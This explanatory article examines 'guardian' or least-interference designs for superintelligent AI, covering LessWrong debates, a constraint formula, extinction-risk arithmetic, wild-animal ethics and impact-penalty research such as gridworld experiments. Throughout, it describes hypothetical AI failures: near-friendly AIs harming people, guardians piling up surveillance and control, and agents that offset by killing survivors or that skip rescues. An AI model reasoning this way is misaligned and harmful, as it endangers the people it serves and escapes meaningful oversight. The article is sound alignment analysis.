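# Least-interference designs for friendly AI

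## The proposal and its parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, coined the term "friendly AI" for a very capable AI built so that its actions are good for people. The term usually refers to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly every task that takes thought. Most designs for friendly AI would have such a machine improve the world. A least-interference design would instead have it stop anything from destroying humanity, or all life, and otherwise leave the world alone. From here on, "guardian" means a superintelligence with those instructions.

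The idea has come up many times, often on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a post there, describes a "shield AI". Other writers have proposed an "AI Nanny" and a night-watchman AI, and Yudkowsky has imagined an AI that fades into the background. These designs are appealing because anyone can tell a living planet from a dead one, even though nobody knows how to write down everything that makes a human life go well. It is an open question whether a designer could build a guardian AI knowing only how to make that distinction.

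### Why ask for less

The case for making a small request of an AI starts from how hard it is to specify a large one. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), that the danger from a superintelligence is indifference, not malice. People need energy and matter to stay alive, and a machine with an unrelated goal could find other uses for both. A goal that leaves people out therefore doesn't protect them, but human values are hard to include because they are extremely complicated and nobody can see all of that complexity by introspection. A short list of rules will miss something. The stock example is an AI told to maximise human pleasure that puts everybody on a dopamine drip.

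Values also change. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an AI with the explicit morals of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But letting an AI's values drift wouldn't solve the problem, because most random changes to a set of values make it worse. They suggested that the AI might instead do what people would have told it to do if they knew everything it knows, thought as fast as it does and could reflect on themselves as it can. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is a similar proposal, and also very hard to engineer, in which an AI acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

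*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* treats the goals of an advanced AI as a utility function, a rule that gives each state of affairs a number according to its value, and finds such goals difficult to specify. A guardian might save much of this work, because its designer only has to distinguish worlds in which life goes on from worlds in which it doesn't, without putting a number on art, justice or pleasure. And since people keep charge of their own customs, nobody has to build the morals of a particular time permanently into the machine.

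*Ghosts in the Machine*, another LessWrong post, argues that a friendly AI's conscience is the AI itself, built by the programmers, and not a restraint added to a selfish AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues had made a similar point with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. They argued that most goals should be stable in the same way, provided that the AI can correctly foresee what a change to its own code would do. For a guardian, this means that standing back has to be part of the machine's goal, not a rule that holds it in check. It also means that the machine would protect a mistake in its goal as strongly as it protects the rest.

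### Almost friendly

*The AI design space near the FAI* ("FAI" stands for friendly AI), a LessWrong draft in circulation by May 2012, gives a sharper form of that last worry. It argues that a nearly friendly AI can be more dangerous than one whose makers never tried to make it friendly. In one example, an AI that truly loves mankind concludes, by a chain of reasoning too long for anyone to follow, that mankind is like an old, sick dog, and releases a virus that makes everyone blissfully happy until they die. In another, an AI cuts each person's brain in two to satisfy the slightly different desires of the two hemispheres.

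The reasoning is that if an AI's only goal is to help humans and its makers get that goal slightly wrong, everything it does will be directed at humans in pursuit of the wrong goal. A bug in an AI with no special interest in people may affect something else entirely. The draft's author, a software developer, had little hope that programmers would avoid such bugs, since they mostly work by running a program and fixing whatever goes wrong, and can't even write an autopilot that is safe on the first try.

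The draft also uses a fact from geometry. It treats each thing the designers must get right as one dimension of a space, with the friendly design at the centre. A team that stays within a fixed tolerance on every dimension produces a design somewhere in a cube around that centre. The designs whose overall distance from the centre is within the same tolerance fill a ball inside the cube. The ball's share of the cube falls quickly as dimensions are added, from 79% in two dimensions to 52% in three and about a quarter of one percent in ten, so small errors on each dimension can add up to a design outside the ball. The geometry doesn't show whether such designs are monstrous or only a bit disappointing, and the draft has only examples to address that question.

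The half of the argument about indifferent AIs drew most of the criticism. One commenter replied that nearly all AIs without a concern for people would kill them, because almost anything an AI does takes resources and people are the nearest ones. The draft's answer was that this prediction rests on many assumptions at once: that the AI doesn't break itself early on, that it has no preference for keeping complex things it could never restore, and that it won't give up even a small fraction of its resources or accept a small delay. The draft's only evidence was evolution, which it described as a process without a trace of friendliness that still produced a species that signs treaties on whaling. Others objected that the evolution of social primates was hardly free of friendliness, and that humans will naturally find the human goal system agreeable. A single case, judged by those who benefited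 from it, is weak support for trusting an indifferent superintelligence.

The other half was better received. One critic thought people were far more likely to build an AI that simply kills everyone, but still wanted more attention given to the bad designs close to the good one. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (SI is the Singularity Institute) gives a practical reason for doing so. Even if a design has been proved friendly on paper, programmers will introduce compromises and errors when they build it, so the running system will not be provably friendly.

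The AI researcher Richard Loosemore doesn't accept that near misses of this kind could happen. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he concludes that an AI programmed to be friendly that then did something monstrous in the name of friendliness would be logically incoherent at a very basic level. He expects such a machine to notice the incoherence and modify itself into something more stable and probably safer. The right question here seems to be the one *Ghosts in the Machine* raises about any decision an AI might make: where in its code does the decision come from? If the machine's goal includes what its makers meant, it has a reason to correct a mismatch between their words and their meaning, and Loosemore's confidence seems to require a goal of this kind. A machine whose goal consists of the words alone would have no mismatch to correct.

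If near misses are a real danger, they are a reason both for and against building a guardian. There is less in a guardian's goal to get wrong, but it still treats people as special. If its makers gave it a slightly mistaken idea of what counts as keeping someone alive, it would be an almost-friendly AI itself, and it would pursue that mistaken goal very persistently.

### The Unobtrusive Guardian

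One of the plainest descriptions of a guardian comes from a 2012 LessWrong discussion of a webcomic in which an AI maximises total human happiness. The AI discovers Felix, a man who can feel more happiness than everyone else combined, so it makes the rest of humanity build pyramids for him and forbids them to kill themselves. Philosophers call a being like Felix a utility monster.

One commenter argued that if a moral code holds for all minds, an AI could work it out much as one works out mathematics, but if there is no such code, any friendly AI would be "a straitjacket of humanity". In the commenter's view, it would at best enforce some of our present customs and make them permanent (usually called lock-in, an arrangement of the world that later generations cannot undo), and at worst enforce something like the pyramids.

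Others objected to the word "any". One replied that if no possible AI could satisfy us, then nothing could, and the AI is not the problem. The commenter answered that mankind might be most satisfied *in* a straitjacket, because mankind isn't sane, and that survival and freedom, both of which people value, conflict here: "Survival without freedom is bad. Freedom without survival is nonsense." The opponent then described an AI that does nothing in our world but would intervene in slightly worse ones. The commenter said such an AI is no more useful than a brick, and later argued that an AI that fitted itself perfectly to whatever mankind does would never stop mankind from doing anything, even risking extinction, so one might as well declare a brick all-powerful and friendly.

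The commenter granted that some AI could do better than a brick. It might sit inside Jupiter, nudge away comets and asteroids, and move the Earth as the sun burned out. The commenter thought the problem would start when the AI had to choose between very similar worlds, but then suggested that even the asteroid-stopper might be a straitjacket for intelligent life. Mankind could be "a wrong thing entirely" that ought to be free to kill itself, the commenter argued, after which the meteorites should fall "so that ants get a chance". The opponent found this hard to believe, because whatever evolved next would owe nothing to human values and would be unlikely to share them. The commenter replied that two things can resemble each other because they have a common cause.

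Separately, a user answered the original claim with a design called the Unobtrusive Guardian. This friendly AI concludes that people are so averse to a straitjacket that it must never interfere with what humans do themselves. It stays out of the way until it spots an outside threat, such as a comet or hostile aliens, which it then destroys. The user immediately added that this was "not a recommended FAI design", only a counterexample to an absolute claim. The first commenter replied that they had already described such an AI and shown that it too "limits opportunities normally available to evolution". They allowed that it was a straitjacket only to a very small extent, because it did very little.

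The counterexample more or less succeeds logically, since the claim was about every friendly AI and its author ended up defending a matter of degree. But the exchange does not supply a design that needs little knowledge of human values. The Unobtrusive Guardian concludes from what people want that it should hold back, so it must already understand what they want rather well. A designer who wants a guardian precisely because nobody can write human values down has to build the restraint in directly.

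### Four blanks

Putting it in by hand means writing something like this:

choose the policy π that makes I(π, b) as small as possible, subject to P(S survives, given π) ≥ 1 − ε

A policy is a plan for what the guardian will do in every situation it might meet. The formula is this reference's reconstruction; nobody in the 2012 exchange wrote one. It has four blanks, all of which a designer must fill before the machine can choose anything.

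- S is the protected set: the beings, species or processes that the guardian must keep alive. The people now living, the human species and all life on Earth are different choices, and a policy that saves one may lose another.
- ε sets the threshold, which is how large or how likely a loss must be before the guardian may act. At ε = 0.01 the guardian tolerates a one percent chance of losing S, and somebody still has to decide whether that means one percent a century or one percent ever.
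- b is the baseline, the course of events with which the designer compares the guardian's effects. It could be the world as it stands today, or the world as it would have gone without any guardian.
- I is the impact measure, a formula that scores how far an agent's actions move the world from the baseline. Researchers have worked on such measures for more ordinary AI systems, in order to limit side effects, the changes an agent causes that its task did not call for.

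The formula has no term that rewards happiness, so the guardian has no reason to give Felix pyramids. If doing nothing scores zero and S is safe enough without help, the guardian does nothing. Safety beyond the threshold earns no credit. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the guardian has two plans, one that gives S a 99.1% chance of survival at an interference score of 3, and one that gives 99.99% at a score of 4. It picks the first. Below the threshold, any amount of interference is acceptable if nothing milder will raise the chance of survival to the threshold.

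In the comet example, a comet is on course to hit the Earth and kill everything on it. Ten years before impact, the guardian changes the comet's speed by about two centimetres a second. Over ten years, this shifts the comet by roughly the radius of the Earth, so it misses. Almost everyone would call this a clear case of protection without interference, without noticing that they had supplied details that were left unstated.

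The choice of protected set, S, seems not to matter for the comet, which would kill people and whales alike, but it does matter if S is whatever intelligent life the Earth might one day produce. This is the serious point behind the remark about ants. A guardian protecting the dinosaurs 66 million years ago would have prevented the impact that allowed mammals to flourish.

The choice of threshold doesn't matter in the comet example either, because the collision is certain and would kill everyone, so every value of ε below 1 gives the same verdict. If the odds of a collision were one in ten thousand, or the comet would kill only a tenth of humanity, the verdict would depend on the value of ε, which nobody has chosen.

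The guardian's apparent impact depends on the baseline. When people compare the world after the rescue with the world of the day before, they find the cities standing and everyone going about their business, so the guardian seems to have changed nothing. But compared with what would have happened without the guardian, its impact is vast, because every later birth and war depends on its push. Comparing with the day before also obscures the choice of impact measure. The push involves little momentum for a superintelligence and overrides no one's choices, but a measure that counted how many later facts came out differently would give it an enormous score.

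Intuition is less helpful in filling in the details when the threat is a virus that a laboratory is about to release, rather than a comet. The Unobtrusive Guardian would not prevent the release, because it never interferes with what humans do. In the formula, that rule gives an infinite score to every policy that stops the laboratory. If the virus makes extinction likelier than ε and nothing short of stopping people will help, every policy that keeps S safe enough has an infinite score. The designer then has to relax the ban on interference or define "survives" as only "survives threats from outside".

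A commenter on *The AI design space near the FAI* had raised the same difficulty about an AI ordered to leave people alone and build its projects out of Jupiter. Such an AI would be interfering with humanity if it prevented anyone on Earth from developing another AI, but if it didn't, somebody might later build one that turns the planet into paperclips. The draft's author thought the interference was acceptable and expected a smarter AI to find a less clumsy method than banning all AI development, but didn't say what that method would be.

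## What has to be kept alive, and how surely

"Keep humanity alive" could mean protecting the human species or protecting every human being. A guardian of the species could allow a nuclear war that a guardian of every human being would have to stop. The protected set, S, and the threshold, ε, determine how much the guardian must do, which could be almost nothing or could include running every hospital on the planet.

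### The human species and every human

To keep the species going, a guardian needs only enough people to start again. It could maintain a shelter deep underground with ten thousand volunteers, which would insure the species against nearly any war or epidemic. This would involve very little interference, since everyone outside would carry on as before until they died. The guardian might not even stop the comet in the earlier example. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, reports that an asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that hit the Earth 66 million years ago, might wipe out humanity, though some scholars believe that some human populations would survive. With ε at 0.01, a guardian that was 99% sure those scholars were right would let the asteroid hit.

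Few people who ask for a guardian have this in mind. The obvious fix is to count deaths, but the designer must then decide how many are too many. The figures below come from the World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). Each guardian in the table also does everything that the guardians above it do.

| The guardian acts against | Deaths | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
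| Extinction | None so far | Deflect comets, stop the worst engineered viruses |
| Mass catastrophe | 9.4 million from COVID-19 in 2021 | Stop pandemics and large wars early |
| Murder | Fewer than 1.8 million a year | Know what is happening in every home |
| Accidents | Fewer than 1.8 million a year on the roads | Supervise driving, swimming and ladders |
| Disease | 9.5 million from heart disease and 6.8 million from stroke in 2023 | Supply treatment and see that people take it |
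| All death, including ageing | 61 million in 2023 | Rebuild the human body |

Murder and road accidents are both outside the seven largest causes of death in WHO's ranking. The seventh, cancer of the lungs and airways, killed 1.8 million people, so that is the upper limit for each.

A death toll can't distinguish a catastrophe from ordinary life, because heart disease killed more people in 2023 than COVID-19 did in its worst year. A guardian told to stop anything that kills nine million people in a year would have to treat both as emergencies. To single out the pandemic, the designer must add a condition such as "sudden" or "unusual", and "unusual" depends on a baseline. The number of deaths also doesn't show how intrusive the guardian's work would be. Preventing murder would save far fewer lives than curing heart disease, but the guardian would have to watch people in private, whereas it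 could simply offer a heart drug to anyone who wanted it.

The probability in the formula is also a problem because, read literally, the chance that "every human" survives is the chance that nobody dies. Our World in Data (2023) puts the world's population at about 8.2 billion in 2025, so with ε at 0.01 each person's risk of death would have to be roughly one in 800 billion. The actual risk is about 1 in 130 a year, given the 63 million deaths in 2025 that Statistics Times (2025) reports from United Nations data. A designer could instead apply the threshold to each person separately, requiring at least a 99% chance of surviving the year. The average person already has that, so the guardian would ignore most young adults and focus on the very old and the very ill.

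Births would also add to the guardian's work. Our World in Data gives 132 million for 2025, and if births stayed at that level and nobody died, the population would double in about 62 years. The guardian would have to make room for the added people or limit their number. If S includes people who are not yet born, limiting births is also the easiest way to meet the threshold, because someone who never exists can't die. If S includes only people alive when the guardian starts work, the guardian has no reason to protect anyone born later. If everybody freely decided to have no children, nobody would die early, but a guardian of the species would have to talk some people out of it or raise children from stored cells.

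An AI that guards every human would have to forbid suicide, as the AI in the Felix webcomic does, and stop people from refusing treatment or climbing dangerous mountains. To exempt deaths that people choose, the designer would have to define when a choice is really someone's own, as well as how to tell the living from the dead. Choices are hard to classify this way because a smoker may have tried to quit ten times, and a patient may want to die during a depression that would lift in a month. A reckless driver also accepts a risk on behalf of the passengers.

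### Predators and prey

The next protected set is every sentient animal, meaning any that can feel pain or pleasure. Lions kill gazelles and starve without prey, so to keep both alive, the guardian would have to end predation and feed the lions some other way.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *The Moral Problem of Predation* that people have a moral reason to end predation if they ever can. Most of us accept that suffering is bad for an animal when people cause it, and it is no better for the animal when a tiger does. Anyone who can prevent it therefore has a reason to do so, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. McMahan says people could either sterilise predators so that their species gradually die out or change their genes so that their descendants eat plants. A guardian of individual animals could use either method, since both can end a species without killing any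 of its members.

The most common objection is that without predators, herbivores would multiply until they starved. McMahan thinks this is a strong objection to almost any attempt made now, but he expects the science of ecology to improve and suggests sterilising some herbivores to control their numbers. *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* argues that before intervening, people would need models that predict the effects on biodiversity, ecosystems and the animals' well-being. A superintelligence might well have such models. Human ignorance is therefore a good reason for people to leave the wild alone, but a much weaker one for a guardian.

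Horta (2015) notes in *The Problem of Evil in Nature* that most animals have huge numbers of young and give them little or no care. In a stable population, only about one of these young per parent survives, so nearly all of them die, many very soon. A sunfish can lay 300 million eggs at a time. If all of them lived and each pair bred only once, one couple would have 45 quadrillion grandchildren. A guardian of every sentient animal would therefore have to prevent nearly all births in the wild, as well as nearly all deaths.

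Horta concludes that suffering and early death far outweigh well-being in nature, and that people should intervene wherever they can reduce the total harm. He grants that many young animals die before they can feel anything, which weakens the conclusion by an unknown amount. His argument is about how well animals' lives go, whereas the guardian's formula measures only whether they continue, so a guardian that kept a starving animal alive in pain for years would satisfy it.

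Clare Palmer (2015), in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, defends a laissez-faire view. She thinks we must not harm wild animals, but have a duty to help them only if an earlier relation creates one, as when people breed an animal that can't look after itself. In her view, we do nothing wrong if we leave the gazelle to the lion, because we didn't cause its trouble. She expects some interventions, such as vaccinating animals against very painful diseases, to prevent more suffering than they cause, so her argument doesn't rely on ignorance of the consequences. She also allows that climate change may be creating duties to many wild animals by making people partly responsible for their situation.

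Faria (2015), in *Disentangling Obligations of Assistance*, replies with a choice between two buttons. Button A makes all humans immune to lethal cancers, and button B does so only for humans who have the kind of relation to us that Palmer requires. Both buttons take the same effort to press. Faria argues that on Palmer's view we must press B but needn't press A, which most people would find odd. Faria also asks why we should help distant strangers after an earthquake that nobody caused. Palmer had pointed to the social connections between almost all people, but Faria answers that some people have no such connections and that we should help them anyway.

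The button case is hard to reject when helping takes no sacrifice, but it doesn't settle what we owe when helping takes a large one. Faria thinks the harm in the wild is so great that preventing it would usually justify the sacrifice. *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition* (2016) also finds that Palmer's arguments don't show that we have no duty to assist wild animals.

Even if Palmer is right, a guardian need not leave the lions alone, because she holds that helping wild animals is permitted. A designer who wants to ban intervention needs something closer to the position of the philosopher Tom Regan, who held that our main duty to wild animals is to let them be, since they are generally competent to live their own lives. McMahan replies that this may be true of species but is false of individual prey. In some species, only about 1% of those born reach adulthood. He compares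 leaving prey to fend for themselves with standing by during the Rwandan genocide in the name of self-determination.

### Every species, or life as a process

A guardian of every species has to keep lions hunting, or at least keep enough of them alive. It would disagree most clearly with a guardian of individual animals over the Siberian tiger. Only several hundred are left, and McMahan argues that losing them would probably have a negligible effect on the region's ecology. A guardian of species would have to save them, while a guardian of individuals would let these tigers live out their lives and make sure they had no cubs. People have already faced a similar choice on an island in Lake Superior where the wolves were dying out. Three ecologists wanted to bring in more, partly to stop the moose from destroying the plants. McMahan would rather control the moose by sterilisation, once that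 is possible.

A complete list of species would include some that nobody wants. McMahan's examples are HIV and the Ebola virus, which the guardian might have to preserve in a freezer if viruses count. The guardian would also have to stop a good deal of farming, fishing and building. McMahan's deeper objection is to treating each existing species as irreplaceable. If a new species can never make up for the loss of an old one, every extinction in history has made the world worse, including any that had to happen for humans to evolve. A guardian whose goal included today's list would apply that doubtful standard to everything that evolves from now on.

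An AI that protected life as an evolving process would not need a fixed list of what to keep alive. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston writes in *Disvalues in Nature* that "nature is processes as much as products". Elsewhere, he asks whether the Earth is good at producing diversity and complexity, and whether its evils fit into that work. An AI protecting the process would allow predation and extinction. But the process is extremely hard to stop. *Extinction of the human species* counts five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years, each eliminating more than 75% of species, and evolution continued after every one. The AI would have had no reason to prevent any of them, and would have no reason to save humanity now. It might even have to restrain people if they began replacing evolved organisms with designed ones.

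The guardian would also need a definition of life. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) lists "What is 'life'?" among the questions that people must answer before they hand control to a superintelligence. He warns that a goal that seems clear to its makers may turn out to be undefined once the machine understands the world better. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether software that copies itself and evolves would count as life. If it did, a planet with nothing but computers might meet the guardian's goal.

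### How sure, and for how long

Suppose the risk of losing S is r every year. The chance that S survives T years is then (1 − r)^T. When r is small, the total risk is roughly r times T, so to keep the total below ε the guardian must keep r below about ε/T. With ε at 0.01, this allows a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for a century, 1 in 100,000 for a thousand years and 1 in 100 million for a million years.

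The risk to the human species from natural threats may already be within some of these limits. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate this risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. They conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because at that rate the formula gives a chance of less than one in a million of lasting that long. The risk is probably also below 1 in 87,000, a rate at which the chance is about one in ten. From the longer record of the genus *Homo*, they conclude that it is probably below 1 in 870,000.

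At that last rate, humanity would have a 99.9% chance of surviving natural threats for a thousand years, so a guardian with no other threats to consider would do nothing. Over a million years, the chance of survival falls to 32%, and the guardian would have to cut the risk more than a hundredfold. It would then have to prepare for very rare events. *Extinction of the human species* describes flood basalts, huge lava flows that last hundreds of thousands of years and occur about once every 20 to 30 million years. The chance that one starts in the next million years is 3 to 5%. If such an event could end humanity, that risk alone would exceed the threshold, and the guardian would need a way to stop the lava or keep people alive through it.

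The long record of survival offers no such reassurance about dangers that people have only recently learned to create. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone would release a virus that kills everybody, the guardian would have to stop 99% of these releases to meet the thousand-year target and 99.999% to meet the million-year target. It might meet the thousand-year target by watching a few hundred well-equipped laboratories and ignoring everyone else. To meet the million-year target, it couldn't ignore people's garages if they accounted for more than one hundred-thousandth of the danger. Where watching wasn't reliable enough, it would have to control who may own the equipment.

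This is why requiring near-certainty gives a guardian an incentive to keep adding monitoring and control. Tegmark says that any AI trying to maximise its chance of reaching a goal has a similar incentive to acquire better sensors, more resources and more information. A guardian with a risk threshold can in principle stop once it meets the threshold. But when the permitted risk is 1 in 100 million a year, the chance that its sensors or theories are wrong may be larger. It might never be able to establish that it had done enough, and in practice it would behave much like Tegmark's maximiser.

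An instruction to protect S forever is stricter still. If r stays constant at any value above zero, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time. The guardian could keep the total risk within 1% forever only if the yearly risk kept falling. For example, if the risk were 0.5% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total would never exceed 1%. Tegmark also points out that physics may not supply a well-defined end of time at which to judge whether an AI has reached its goal.

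### Asking for less certainty

The simplest remedy is a time limit. A guardian responsible for one century may tolerate a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, so it has far less reason to search garages. But with a fixed end date, it has no reason to care what happens afterwards. If a slightly smaller push would send the comet into an orbit that brought it back in year 101, the guardian would choose the smaller push. A rolling limit works better. It requires that, at every moment, S have a 99% chance of surviving the next hundred years. The comet's return would then fall within the period the guardian must consider while there was still time to act. However, the permitted risk accumulates. At 1% per century, the chance of extinction reaches 50% after about 6,900 years, which is longer than recorded history and may be as much as anyone can sensibly ask.

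Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 relaxes the yearly limit only about as much as making the period ten times shorter, so the million-year guardian would still have to keep the risk near 1 in 10 million a year. A guardian with the looser ε would also ignore a comet with a 9% chance of killing everyone, even if a tiny push would remove the danger. To avoid this, the designer could have the guardian weigh risk against interference instead of acting only when the risk exceeds a fixed limit. But then someone has to decide how much interference a given reduction in extinction risk is worth, and biology can't settle that question.

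The designer could also cap the guardian's effort. This would limit monitoring directly, but the guardian couldn't stop a threat that took more effort than the cap allowed. A guardian told to provide as much safety as it can within the cap will use its whole allowance even in a century with few threats, so it should act only when S falls below the threshold. The hardest part is deciding what to cap. Energy is easy to measure, but a superintelligence might change a country's politics with one well-judged email, using far less energy than it takes to move a comet. The cap would have to apply to interference itself, and the designer can't set it without first saying what course of events the guardian is interfering with.

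## Interference compared with what

Most of the careful work on choosing that course of events, the baseline, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The researchers had a more modest aim than protecting humanity. They wanted a robot carrying a box across a room to leave the vase in its path unbroken, without anyone having to list vases as things to avoid.

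Their usual method is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

reward − β · d(sₜ, s′ₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, s′ₜ is the baseline state at the same time, d measures the distance between them, and β is the weight given to that distance. The guardian's formula makes survival a requirement instead of a reward. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a problem with the right penalty weight can have the same solution as one with a fixed constraint. A baseline that causes a robot to act badly can therefore cause the same problem in a guardian.

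### Three baselines in one town

In 2018, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compared three candidates for s′ₜ in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The number in brackets is when the imagined agent stops acting.

- The starting state, s₀, is the world as it was when the agent began work.
- The never-acted baseline, sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
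- Stepwise inaction, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it did except its last action.

Suppose a disease is about to reach a town of 1,000 people, where it would kill 10, and a guardian's task is to vaccinate everyone. The vaccine will prevent those deaths, but a year later it will kill 3 people whom the disease would have spared, unless the guardian gives them an antidote. The distance between two worlds is the number of people who are alive in one but not the other, leaving out all other births and deaths for now.

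| What the guardian does | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaccinates | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Vaccinates and gives the antidote | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Does both, then kills the 10 survivors | 10 | 0 | 26 |

In the first two columns of figures, the score is the distance after all the events have happened, and the guardian receives that penalty again at every later step. Under stepwise inaction, the score is the sum of the penalties for each action, each applied only once.

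The starting state seems to give the right answer only because the table leaves out ordinary life. At the world's average rates, about 8 people in a town of 1,000 die each year and about 16 are born. Each death or birth takes the town further from s₀, so the guardian gains by preventing them all and keeping the town as it was on the first day.

The never-acted baseline removes that incentive, because ordinary births and deaths happen there too. But the disease also kills 10 people there. In the real town they are alive, which counts as a deviation for as long as they live, so the guardian can improve its score by killing them. Researchers use the term offsetting for an agent undoing the good results of its own action to return the world to the baseline. The guardian would have to know which 10 people to kill. If it knew only that one person in a hundred would have died, a randomly chosen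 victim would probably have survived in the baseline, and killing them would make the score worse. The incentive therefore grows with the guardian's ability to predict who would have died.

Forbidding all offsetting would be a mistake, though. Giving the antidote also offsets the guardian's own effects, and the never-acted baseline rewards it by lowering the score from 13 to 10.

Under stepwise inaction, killing the survivors carries a penalty of 10, because they would live if the guardian now did nothing. A simple version of this baseline misses delayed effects. At the moment of the injection nobody's survival has changed yet, and by the time the vaccine kills the 3, their deaths are what happens by default, so the guardian is never penalized for them. Researchers therefore add "rollouts", in which a model projects the results of both the action and inaction, assuming the agent does nothing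 more. This gives the table's total of 13. But the guardian then receives the penalty for the 3 deaths when it gives the injections, whether or not it prevents them later. Giving the antidote is a new departure from doing nothing and adds another penalty of 3, so the guardian lets them die.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show the same fault with a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. With stepwise inaction, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and gains nothing by closing it. They conclude that whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect was part of the task. In the town, the purpose of the vaccination included the survival of the 10 but not the deaths of the 3, and a count of lives doesn't capture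 that difference.

### When doing nothing is fatal

Doing nothing is harmless for a robot with a box, but for a guardian it is harmless only when there is no threat. When there is a threat, inaction is the baseline in which the people it protects die. A count like the one above would therefore treat every rescue as interference and letting people die as no interference.

Such a guardian acts only to meet the survival requirement, and does no more than it must. If only the species has to survive, ten thousand people in a deep shelter are enough, and this baseline gives the guardian a reason to stop there. If a comet kills everyone in the never-acted world, saving all 8.2 billion people is a deviation of 8.2 billion, while filling the shelter is a deviation of only ten thousand, so the guardian interferes least by rescuing as few people as the requirement allows. If S is every human now alive,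 the requirement rules this out, but everything outside S is still exposed. With a count that included whales, the guardian could deflect the comet to save the people and then reduce its deviation by killing the whales, since they die in the never-acted world.

Leike, Martic and colleagues warned in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that an inaction baseline causes problems when the default outcome is undesirable, because the agent may avoid its task or undo it afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) defend the baseline as representing only what happens by default, not what is safe. If the default is bad, the agent didn't cause it, so they don't count it as a side effect. That is reasonable for a shopping robot, which nobody has asked to prevent disasters. For a guardian, it relies on a moral difference between causing deaths and allowing them, which is strange to build into a machine whose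 purpose is to stop deaths.

Comparing with inaction can also hide harm that the agent causes. In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill the coffee inside, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Similarly, if everyone would be dead next year if the guardian did nothing, deaths that it causes this year soon stop counting against it.

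Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives a small version of the comet problem. People want to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, but a single low-impact AI won't help, because deflecting an asteroid is a very large effect. The paper suggests using two AIs, Alice and Bob, each of which works out one coordinate and judges its own effects on the assumption that the other is switched off. If Bob is off, the laser misses whatever Alice does, so supplying her coordinate has very little effect and she can do it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. In fact both are very probably on, and the laser hits. This allows one rescue despite the penalty, but only after people have noticed the asteroid, built the laser and divided up the work, whereas the Unobtrusive Guardian was supposed to notice the threat and deal with it unasked.

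*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a penalty for side effects can discourage rescue. Its simulated world is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child inside it. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, lost 0.01 for each step and got nothing for saving anyone. In one layout, a vat with a person inside stood on the shortest path to the goal. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat and freed the person in 98.7% of rounds, but only because it was taking the shortest path. With a penalty for side effects, the rate fell to 0.3%, and it was no higher in the other three layouts with a trapped person. Rates reached 99.5% or more only with an added reward for which the agent imagined itself in the other's position.

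### The gridworld experiments

The tests of baselines grew out of a simpler one. In 2017, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of "gridworlds", grids of at most ten squares by ten, to check whether agents behave safely. In the gridworld for side effects, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer one pushes it somewhere the agent could move it back from. A score hidden from the agent deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. The team tested two leading kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, on the whole set. Both collected the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores in problems like this one. The researchers expected this, because neither agent had any mechanism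 for avoiding side effects.

Nothing in the box world moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting state is the same as the world in which the agent never acted. Krakovna and colleagues added a conveyor belt in their 2018 work to separate the two. In one gridworld, the belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent heads for a goal elsewhere. In another, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 rounds with each combination of baseline and distance measure, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored the best behaviour as 1 and the behaviour they wanted to avoid as 0.

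The main measure was relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making possible states of the world unreachable. With the starting state as baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, because letting the person eat it would have made every state in which the sushi exists unreachable. With either inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1. In the vase world, the agent scored 0 with the never-acted baseline when the measure also counted how long it takes to reach a state. It took the vase off the belt, collected its points and put the vase back to be smashed, which is the same problem as in the vaccination example. The stepwise inaction baseline prevented this under every measure. In the original box world, success depended on the distance measure, not the baseline.

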